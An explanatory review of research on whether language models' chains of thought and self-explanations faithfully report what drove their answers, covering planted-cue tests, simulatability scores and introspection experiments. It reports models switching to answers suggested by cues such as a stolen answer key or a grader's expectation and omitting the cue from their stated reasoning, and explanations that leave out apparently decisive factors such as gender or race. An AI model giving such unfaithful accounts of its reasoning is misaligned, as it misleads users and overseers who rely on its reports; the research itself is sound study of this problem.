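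Young extended the test to twelve models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 of the cases with a text cue. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning included an acknowledgement of relying on the cue.

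| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in tags attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth cue, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be useful. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. Models acknowledged cues that involved breaking rules more often than cues that involved social pressure. This is a problem in everyday use because users often mention their own opinion or an expert's but seldom supply stolen answers.

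Young's keyword search also found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it in their responses. The evidence does not establish this, because the prompt asked only for a choice of answer, and a short response leaves out most of the reasoning. But whether or not the models suppress it, a user who sees only the response would be unaware of the cue's influence.

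### What counts as acknowledging a cue

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed between the experiments, and the two judges probably used different criteria. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought and found that the overall faithfulness rate varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on the classifier. Young concluded that faithfulness, measured in this way, is not an objective property of a model.

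The classifiers disagreed most about the professor cue. One classifier first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. It counted 97.3% of the chains as acknowledging the cue. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue, counted 53.9%. A chain can mention the professor's opinion, state that the problem will be solved independently, and then arrive at the professor's answer. Such a chain passes the phrase search but misrepresents why the answer changed, so the stricter criterion is closer to faithfulness. The choice of classifier also affects the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the more lenient classifier and seventh under the stricter one.

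Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an account that omits the planted cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any account in words has to leave out most of the vast number of small operations in a network's computation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the planted-cue test counted as faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned the cue far more often when they could use more computation to answer.

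The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much in this test, which counts only cases where the answer changed after the researchers added the cue, so the missing item is usually the one that decided the outcome. A refused applicant would not be satisfied with a list of minor factors that left out the decisive one. A better defence of the models is that some answers would have changed without the cue, since a model that is unsure of a hard question may answer differently from one run to the next. Young's rates don't correct for this.

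### When models stop following cues

The test can assess an explanation only if the cue changes the model's answer. If a model switches its answer on only five questions, there are too few explanations to calculate a reliable rate, and they may be unusual cases. A model that never switches gets no score, although its explanations of ordinary answers may still be unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful.

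Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting any cues. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments must then be wrong, and the researchers found preliminary evidence that a general leaning towards yes or no came before the argument. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. In tests that did plant cues, those two models acknowledged only 39% and 25% of the cues that changed their answers, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can still often leave out what influenced it.

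Cues still affect some answers. The models in Young's experiment switched to the suggested answer in 20% to 45% of trials. Newer closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, also sometimes switch to a wrong answer, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely mention the cue when they do. But the developers of these models release only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit cues that the full reasoning mentions.

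Tests that use wrong hints also make models' accounts seem more faithful than they are. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model given a correct hint can often construct a valid argument for the answer, so its reasoning has no awkward step that needs the hint to explain it. Most information that influences a model in ordinary use is probably helpful.

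### Predicting the answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues designed a test that works even if a model follows no misleading cues. A faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a model's answer, and knowing those criteria should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test applies this idea, known as simulatability, with another language model as the observer.

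For example, GPT-5.2 predicted that a saleswoman with a low salary would soon leave her company, and gave her very short tenure (up to two years) as the strongest risk factor. The researchers then described a similar employee who had been there three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. A reader of the explanation would expect the prediction to change because the main risk factor was gone. All five observer models given the explanation predicted this change, and GPT-5.2 did change its prediction.

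The full experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question and explained its answer, in random order. A predictor model received the question, the answer and a similar second question. It predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then asked the tested model the second question to see which predictions were right. They used five predictor models so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one.

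The questions came from seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs from each. Six contain records about people, used to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, resignation from a job, income, and whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first six, the second question in each pair used a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids the impossible combinations that Burger found among randomly altered ones.

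The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. In 1,000 predictions, errors fall from 300 to 210, a 30% reduction. A score of 1 means that the explanations removed all the errors, zero means that they made no difference, and a negative score means that the predictors did better without them. Dividing by the error rate without explanations adjusts for accurate predictors having less room to improve, but it also makes the score unstable when that rate is low.

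### How much the explanations helped

Explanations raised average prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (normalised gains of 11% to 37%). The table shows a selection of these results. Its last column gives the share of explanations that were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
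| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain, 36.5%. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little or no difference.

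Training seems to help more than the planted-cue results suggest. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The gain stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text, then rose during most of the later stages that turned it into an assistant. It reached 34.3% in the final version of the largest reasoning model. This is evidence, though from only one model family, that rewarding good responses can make explanations more faithful and not only more convincing.

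For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared explanations in the response with the raw chain of thought. The explanations produced higher gains, even though only the chain of thought was sure to come before the answer, where it could have influenced it. The predictors may have found the explanations easier to use, because the chains were more than five times as long and the prompt had asked for the important factors only in the explanation.

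Explanations helped the weaker predictors more. The three weaker predictors improved by 11 to 12 percentage points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were already right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations, improved by about 5. The explanations also removed a larger share of the weaker predictors' errors, about a third compared with less than a quarter for the stronger two.

Part of the improvement came from reducing one kind of error, in which predictors wrongly predicted that a change in the question would change the answer. Without an explanation, the weaker predictors made this error in 30% to 39% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved the rate. A sensible explanation might do this whether or not it described the model's own criteria. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answer also helped, though slightly less.

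The explanations left about two-thirds of the errors uncorrected, and the models' own inconsistency accounts for only some of these. Based on repeated runs, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer could score at most 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above the actual scores of about 35%. Unfaithful explanations don't account for all of the remaining gap, because a predictor can misapply an accurate explanation, and an accurate explanation of one decision may not mention a feature that matters only in the next.

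### Highly misleading explanations

The average normalised gain was lower for the moral dilemmas (6.0%) than for diabetes (42.8%). Explanations from several small models made predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations increased the predictors' errors by almost a third.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a concrete barrier, killing two male doctors, a male executive and another man inside the car. Or it could swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when it can avoid them. When the researchers swapped the genders, both principles still supported hitting the barrier, but GPT-5.2 chose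 to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

In both versions the chosen action killed the men and spared the women, so the victims' gender fits the two decisions better than the stated principles do. One pair of answers can't establish that gender drove the decisions, because each model answered each version only once and might have been undecided. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. Checking whether such an explanation is faithful would require asking the same question many times, which the test didn't do.

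An explanation can also mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation gave her job as an executive as the main reason and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education. The researchers changed race and marital status at the same time, so the example doesn't show which of them reversed the prediction.

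The wider results don't support the idea that models generally conceal their use of sensitive characteristics, though these cases suggest it. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the patient's radiotherapy changed. The models apparently had more trouble describing how they used complicated evidence than disclosing their use of sensitive characteristics.

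Across all the models, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation. The label is somewhat too strong, because all five may also have been wrong without the explanation, in which case it failed to correct their mistake but didn't cause it. But the count also leaves out explanations that misled only three or four of the predictors.

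A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how much its explanation helps. Explanations improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence in its answer and by 4.5 when it reported low confidence. Models very rarely reported low confidence, however, and stated confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct.

### Limits of the prediction test

Correctly predicting a model's answer from its explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Features in real records are related, so an explanation that cites the wrong feature can still lead to the right prediction, as the income rule did for the bank network that used only years in the job. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness and uses it mainly to measure how useful explanations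 are, with both people and language models as observers.

The main results also come from short records and questions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues tried the method on written questions about social stereotypes, where the normalised gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These gains are close to those for the moral dilemmas and well below those for medical records. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to extend the score to long free-form answers. The experiments date from January 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

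None of the tasks gave a model a reason to misreport its criteria, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold if one did. An average could easily hide such misreporting. Suppose a lending model's use of postcodes reverses 2% of its decisions, and its explanations omit postcodes but are otherwise accurate. The explanations could still raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 98%, a normalised gain of 0.93. To find the missing factor, an auditor would have to compare applications that differ only in their postcode.

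## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer can

A language model's explanation can help people predict its answers even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. It may only be good at guessing why a system would give such an answer, as a well-informed observer could be. Or the model may have privileged access, meaning it can use facts about itself that are unavailable to an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs.

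The choice between explanation by introspection and model induction depends largely on whether a model's explanations draw on its own computation or only on information an observer also has. Suppose a bank's language model attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts. If it inferred this from the application and its own answer, the explanation is an inference from behaviour that an analyst could also have made. The analyst could also fit a surrogate model and measure its fidelity. But if the explanation draws on the computation that led to the refusal, it could reveal a factor that the analyst would need thousands of queries to find.

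People often lack this kind of access to themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this history as a reason for caution about claims that language models have such access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists privileged access as one of the field's four core hypotheses.

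### What the observer may do

A model might easily know itself better than an observer who has seen one of its answers, but less well than an analyst who can query it at length. Any claim of privileged access therefore has to specify the observer. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* compares the model with a second model that has the same training and computing resources, and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. By this standard, a model does not show privileged access by testing itself on altered inputs and describing the results, because the second model could run the same tests. According to Singh and colleagues, Song, Lederman and others proposed a different standard in 2025, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

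Some researchers use the word "introspection" more loosely. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They count this as a minimal example of introspection, but not a model's description of how it wrote a "creative" text. Text written at a high temperature often looks erratic, though, so an outsider could probably make the same inference. If so, the temperature example is introspection without privileged access, and would give a bank no reason to prefer the model's account to an analyst's.

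### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. They recorded the first model's responses to many prompts, then trained it further to answer questions about those responses, such as whether its output would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained the second model on the same facts about the first, using 30,000 examples. Both models then predicted how the first would respond to new prompts.

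The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. Each model predicted its own responses better than another model did, even when the other model was generally more capable. The models still predicted their own responses accurately after the researchers deliberately changed their behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the researchers could not produce it on more complex ones.

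A model could simulate itself to predict its own behaviour better than an observer can. It would work out internally what it would answer and then report the relevant property of that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this involves information that an outsider can't recover from the prompt. But a model can do this without knowing why it would give that answer. For example, it could correctly predict that it would approve a loan at an income of £45,000, but the bank could find that out more reliably with a single query.

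The rival model may also have predicted less accurately for reasons unrelated to introspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. A model could then predict itself better because its guesses resemble its own behaviour more than the rival's guesses do. A fairer test would use a rival that behaves almost identically to the model being predicted.

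Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison for grammar. The probability a language model assigns to a sentence shows indirectly whether the sentence fits what the model has learned about the language. A researcher can also ask the model directly whether the sentence is grammatical. If models had privileged access, a model's direct answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, but one may be hard to find in grammar because competent models mostly agree about it, so each has little to report that is unique to itself.

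### Explanations from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access in ordinary-language explanations. They repeated their prediction test after replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer. The table shows the normalised gain in predictive accuracy, averaged over three models per family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference |
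| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The models' own explanations were better in all five families, and the statistical uncertainty is small enough to rule out chance. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain in accuracy. Because the predictors were already right more than 70% of the time without an explanation, the difference is only about half a percentage point to just over one point. Most of these explanations' usefulness seems to come from general knowledge about why someone would give that answer.

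Some of the advantage may come from the model's written reasoning, which it could consult when it wrote its explanation. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

The comparison by Mayne and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that the explanations contain information an observer couldn't derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The rivals explained their own answers, which happened to match the target's, and the researchers had not fitted them to the target's other outputs. An analyst who had studied a few hundred of the target's decisions might close a gap of two or three points.

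### Training a model to report its internals

Models might report more about themselves if developers trained them to do so. The difficulty is finding correct reports to train on, since people can't write them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, get them from outside tools that examine or experiment on the target model. Training minimises

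L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

where M is the target, q is a question about it, T(M, q) is the answer that the tool gives, p is the probability that the explaining model assigns to that answer, and E is the average over questions. If the explainer gives the tool's answer a probability of 0.25, the loss for that question is 1.39. At 0.9, it is 0.11.

The researchers used three kinds of question:

- **Feature descriptions** state what a direction in the target's internal activations represents. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The labels came from a public database, whose descriptions a language model had written from examples of text that activated each feature.
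- **Activation patching** copies internal activity from one run of the target into another. For example, the researchers copy activity from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The explainer has to predict the result.
- **Input ablation** removes part of the input. The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, and the explainer has to predict how the answer would change without the hint.

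The researchers train a copy of the target model to explain the original, which they leave unchanged, so strictly speaking the explainer does not describe itself. They also train other models on the same labels to see whether the copy has an advantage.

On the second and third kinds of question, it did. The table shows how often each explainer predicted the result exactly.

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
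| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Testing both directions shows that neither model won just by being the better explainer. Without training, Qwen3-8B got only 5.0% of the patching questions and 8.9% of the hint questions right. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but removing it actually changed the answer in about two-thirds. Some fine-tuning largely corrected this failure to report hints, which researchers had already found in chains of thought.

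Self-simulation could explain much of this advantage too. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, Qwen can answer the question while ignoring the hint, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. In the patching test, Qwen got 59.9% right when the researchers trained it without the copied activity. That is more than Llama got right with the copied activity, so Qwen's lead doesn't depend on reading that activity.

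### Do similar models explain just as well?

An explainer can't produce feature descriptions by simulating itself in the same way, because it receives only a direction from inside the target, inserted into its input in place of a word. The target wasn't clearly the best explainer on these questions. The table compares explainers for Llama-3.1-8B using two scores, both out of 100. The first is a language model's rating of how closely the description matched the reference. The second measures how well the description predicted where the target's activity would be high, for activations unlike those in the training data.

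| Explainer | Features kept out of training | Ordinary activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. When the researchers used Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and the target itself scored 43.5. Explainers generally did better the more closely their internal activations resembled the target's. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 12.6 to 33.8 on ordinary activations after the researchers trained it to translate between the two models' activations.

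A model is therefore convenient for explaining itself because it already uses the right internal representations, though a closely related model can use them too. Singh and colleagues argue that the model's advantage in studies of this type follows from its architecture, since another model first has to learn a translation, and doesn't show a separate capacity for introspection. The objection is sound, but it matters less to someone who only wants a good explanation. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

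The labels also limit what such training can achieve. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest rating, they attributed about 27% to mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to poor reference labels. In one case, the reference label described a feature as technical terms about computation, although the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The trained explainer had correctly described it as marking contrasts. Li and colleagues still say that anyone relying on these self-reports in a high-stakes setting must check them with more rigorous methods.

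### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself creates an awkward problem, because the training also changes the model. The labels describe its earlier behaviour, so a model that learns them perfectly could end up explaining a version of itself that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated this with labels like those in the hint test. Their training minimises

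explanation loss + λ · behaviour penalty

The explanation loss is the same kind as above, with labels from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the current model's, and λ sets its weight. The penalty reduces changes in behaviour but doesn't prevent them all.

Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. If it has only memorised the labels, it will still report that removing the hint would change its answer.

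The trained models usually reported their current behaviour instead. When a model's report matched only the old labels or only the current behaviour, it matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the models described their original behaviour better than their current behaviour.

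In another experiment, the researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then correctly explained how hints affected its nonsense answers 90.5% of the time, although it had seen no explanations of those answers. A model that had received only the explanation training could explain the first model's nonsense answers no better than chance. Labels from another model also worked to some extent. Llama's labels matched Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases, but a Qwen model trained on them described its own behaviour with 69% accuracy, better than it described Llama's. A Qwen model trained on Qwen's labels reached 88%.

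This is some of the best evidence for privileged access, because the models reported facts about themselves that weren't in the training labels. The likely mechanism is again a form of self-simulation, in which the model works out its current answer and reports it. When the researchers changed internal activity in a way that altered the model's answer, its explanation usually changed in the same direction (correlation 0.89, against 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty), so the answer and explanation seem to share much of their computation.

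A model trained in this way has a practical advantage over a surrogate. If a bank updates the model, it may adjust its explanations by itself, whereas an analyst would have to query it again and refit the surrogate. But the evidence is narrow, because Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one type of cue, and every question was about a cue the researchers had already identified. A lending model might correctly report the effect of a postcode when asked but not mention it unprompted.

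### When the input gives the answer away

Other claims of introspection came from experiments in which models predicted facts about their own internal activity without special training. Singh and colleagues re-examined two of them.

In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues measured some aspect of a model's internal activity as it read sentences about people's actions. They labelled each sentence by whether the measurement was high or low, then showed the model a list of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. The model appeared to need access to its own activity to do this correctly.

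But a label can come from internal activity and still be predictable from the text. If the measured activity is high for sentences about unethical acts, the model can predict the label from what the sentence describes. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them in context. It predicted one type of label at least as well as the model did. For another type, they shuffled the ethical labels before deriving the measurement, so that the measurement no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy fell to nearly that of always choosing the more common label.

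The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tested conflicts between what a model has learned and information in the prompt, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. Models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their internal activity favoured each answer. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time about the learned answer and 54% about the one in the prompt. A classifier that saw only the representations of "France" and "Rome" got 50% and 55%. The classifier also did better than Gemma-3-27B.

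The comparison was uneven, because the classifier had hundreds of training examples and the models had only 30 in their prompts. It still shows that the information was available in the input, so the models' success is not evidence that they used any other source, or that they relied on the input.

### Noticing an altered activation

A better experiment would change something inside the model without changing the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with Claude models in 2025, using a technique called concept injection. The experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, roughly by comparing the model's activity on the word for that concept with its average activity on other words. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that such a "thought" may be injected and asks what it detects. The experimenter then adds the pattern to the model's activity in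 some trials but not in others.

Some Claude models reported an injection in a meaningful share of the trials that had one and rarely reported one in the trials that didn't. An observer who saw only the prompt could not tell these trials apart, because the prompt was the same in both. The experiment therefore requires privileged access by design, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's trials don't show what the model detected. An injection also puts the model in an unusual state, and the trials couldn't separate detecting altered activity from detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third type of trial, in which the prompt insisted that the model was obsessed with a concept but the researchers didn't alter its internal activity. Gemma-3-27B reported 10.9% of real injections and never reported one in ordinary trials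 without an injection, but it reported one in 48.5% of the trials with the strange prompt.

The researchers then gave the models three possible answers. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B did about as well as chance. With another, it gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
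| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama detected most of the injections but attributed them to the prompt almost as often as it correctly identified them as injections. Its answers were still somewhat informative, because it reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when the researchers had manipulated the prompt. But the rates varied widely between concepts, and someone who relied on the model's account of what had happened would often have been wrong. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often guessed common words.

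Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason not to read too much into success at such tasks. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, one of which they had altered internally, and asked it which one. It chose correctly 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier, trained on 288 examples to read the model's internal activity just before it answered, was right 99.1% of the time.

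Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2%, compared with about 11% for chance. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to find. A model can learn to report that trace without being able to report subtler things, such as why it refused a loan. The model's accuracy also depended on where the researchers made the change, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they altered a slightly later layer.

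### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that evidence of introspection must meet. One is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states that an observer can't recover from the input. The experiments with high and low labels failed this condition, while concept injection met it.

The other condition is second-order computation, which means the model must represent its own internal state and base its report on that representation. Using an internal state isn't enough. A model uses its internal activity to classify a film review as positive, but that isn't introspection. Similarly, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold could be highly accurate without representing its own activity as such.

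Accuracy alone can't establish the second condition, because a simple detector and a genuine self-monitor could give identical reports. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the two would behave differently, and for evidence inside the network. They conclude that the experiments haven't shown that models can introspect, but they don't rule it out.

For explaining a decision, the second condition is probably too strict. An applicant refused by a bank needs the model's report to depend on whatever caused the refusal, so that a different cause would have produced a different report. The model doesn't need a concept of its own internal states for this, and a simple detector could do it if it responded to the right thing. The strange-prompt trials are a problem for explanations because they show reports that depend on the wrong thing.

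### Looking for the source of a report

Plunkett and colleagues designed an experiment in 2025 in which a model couldn't guess the right explanation from common sense. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had randomly generated weights for five attributes, such as a flat's size and price, and these weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated each model's actual weights from its choices, then asked it in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered.

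As Singh and colleagues describe the results, the weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised this to about 0.75 for products not in those examples. Untrained versions of the models couldn't guess the weights at all, so the reports must have come from something the models had learned about their own choices. But they may have come from stored facts about the models' preferences rather than from observing the decision as it happened.

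Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of such reports inside the network. They repeated the experiment with open models of several sizes. All learned to make the choices, but only the largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to report the random preferences behind them, and it did so later in training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

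The difference seems to lie in where the network stores the preferences. A network processes text in a sequence of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights layer by layer and found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by step 3,000. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can't reach preferences stored too late in the sequence. To test this, they trained the smaller Qwen3-14B, which normally couldn't report its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

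They then tried to identify faithful models without reading the reports. For each of 32 new imaginary people, they trained two models that made good choices, one that reported its preferences accurately and one that didn't. They estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

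This result is relevant to the question of access because it suggests that accurate reports came from some of the same components as the decisions. But every faithful model in the comparison started from the checkpoint at step 3,000, and every unfaithful one from the checkpoint at step 1,000, so the score could reflect some other difference between the two checkpoints. An average of 0.34 is also far from complete overlap. The method would be more convincing if it could identify unfaithful reports in models with a different training history.

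### The contest with a fitted surrogate

The most useful comparison for a bank would be between the model's own explanation and a surrogate fitted with a known number of queries. Binder and colleagues came closest to this. They trained another large language model on 30,000 examples of the target's behaviour, and it still predicted the target less accurately than the target predicted itself. But an analyst would choose a simpler surrogate that people can read, and would be free to pick the most informative queries.

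The experiments with imaginary people used a surrogate as the standard for judging the model's reports, so the two didn't compete. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula for predicting a choice between two options, to the model's choices and treated the regression's weights as the correct answer. This was reasonable because they had trained the model to follow a weighted sum, which a regression can recover. Singh and colleagues note that the model had privileged access only compared with an observer confined to a single conversation. Anyone who could sample its choices could estimate the weights too.

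Similarly, in the hint experiments, Li and colleagues determined the correct answer by removing the hint and asking the target model again, so an observer allowed one extra query would have beaten every explainer they trained.

In a fairer comparison, the model would explain its decisions, an analyst would get a fixed number of queries, and both would predict the model's answers to the same new applications. Increasing the number of queries would show when the analyst's surrogate predicts better than the self-explanation. The result would depend heavily on whether the analyst knew what to look for. If changing the postcode reverses 2% of a lending model's decisions, an analyst who suspects this and makes only that change to 100 random applications has an 87% chance of seeing at least one reversal. An analyst who doesn't suspect it may never run the test, and that is when a self-explanation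 would be most valuable. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers had chosen the factor in advance and asked the model about it.

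## What each approach requires and costs

Even if a language model has little information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out, its explanation may be worth having because it takes almost no effort to obtain. The choice between approaches therefore depends on practical matters as well as faithfulness. The table compares built-in explanations, model induction and a language model's account in its own words. The last column covers replacing the target with a model simple enough to read.

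| | Built-in explanation | Model induction | Asking a language model | Readable replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Control of the target's design or training | Queries | One more message | Training data and authority to replace the target |
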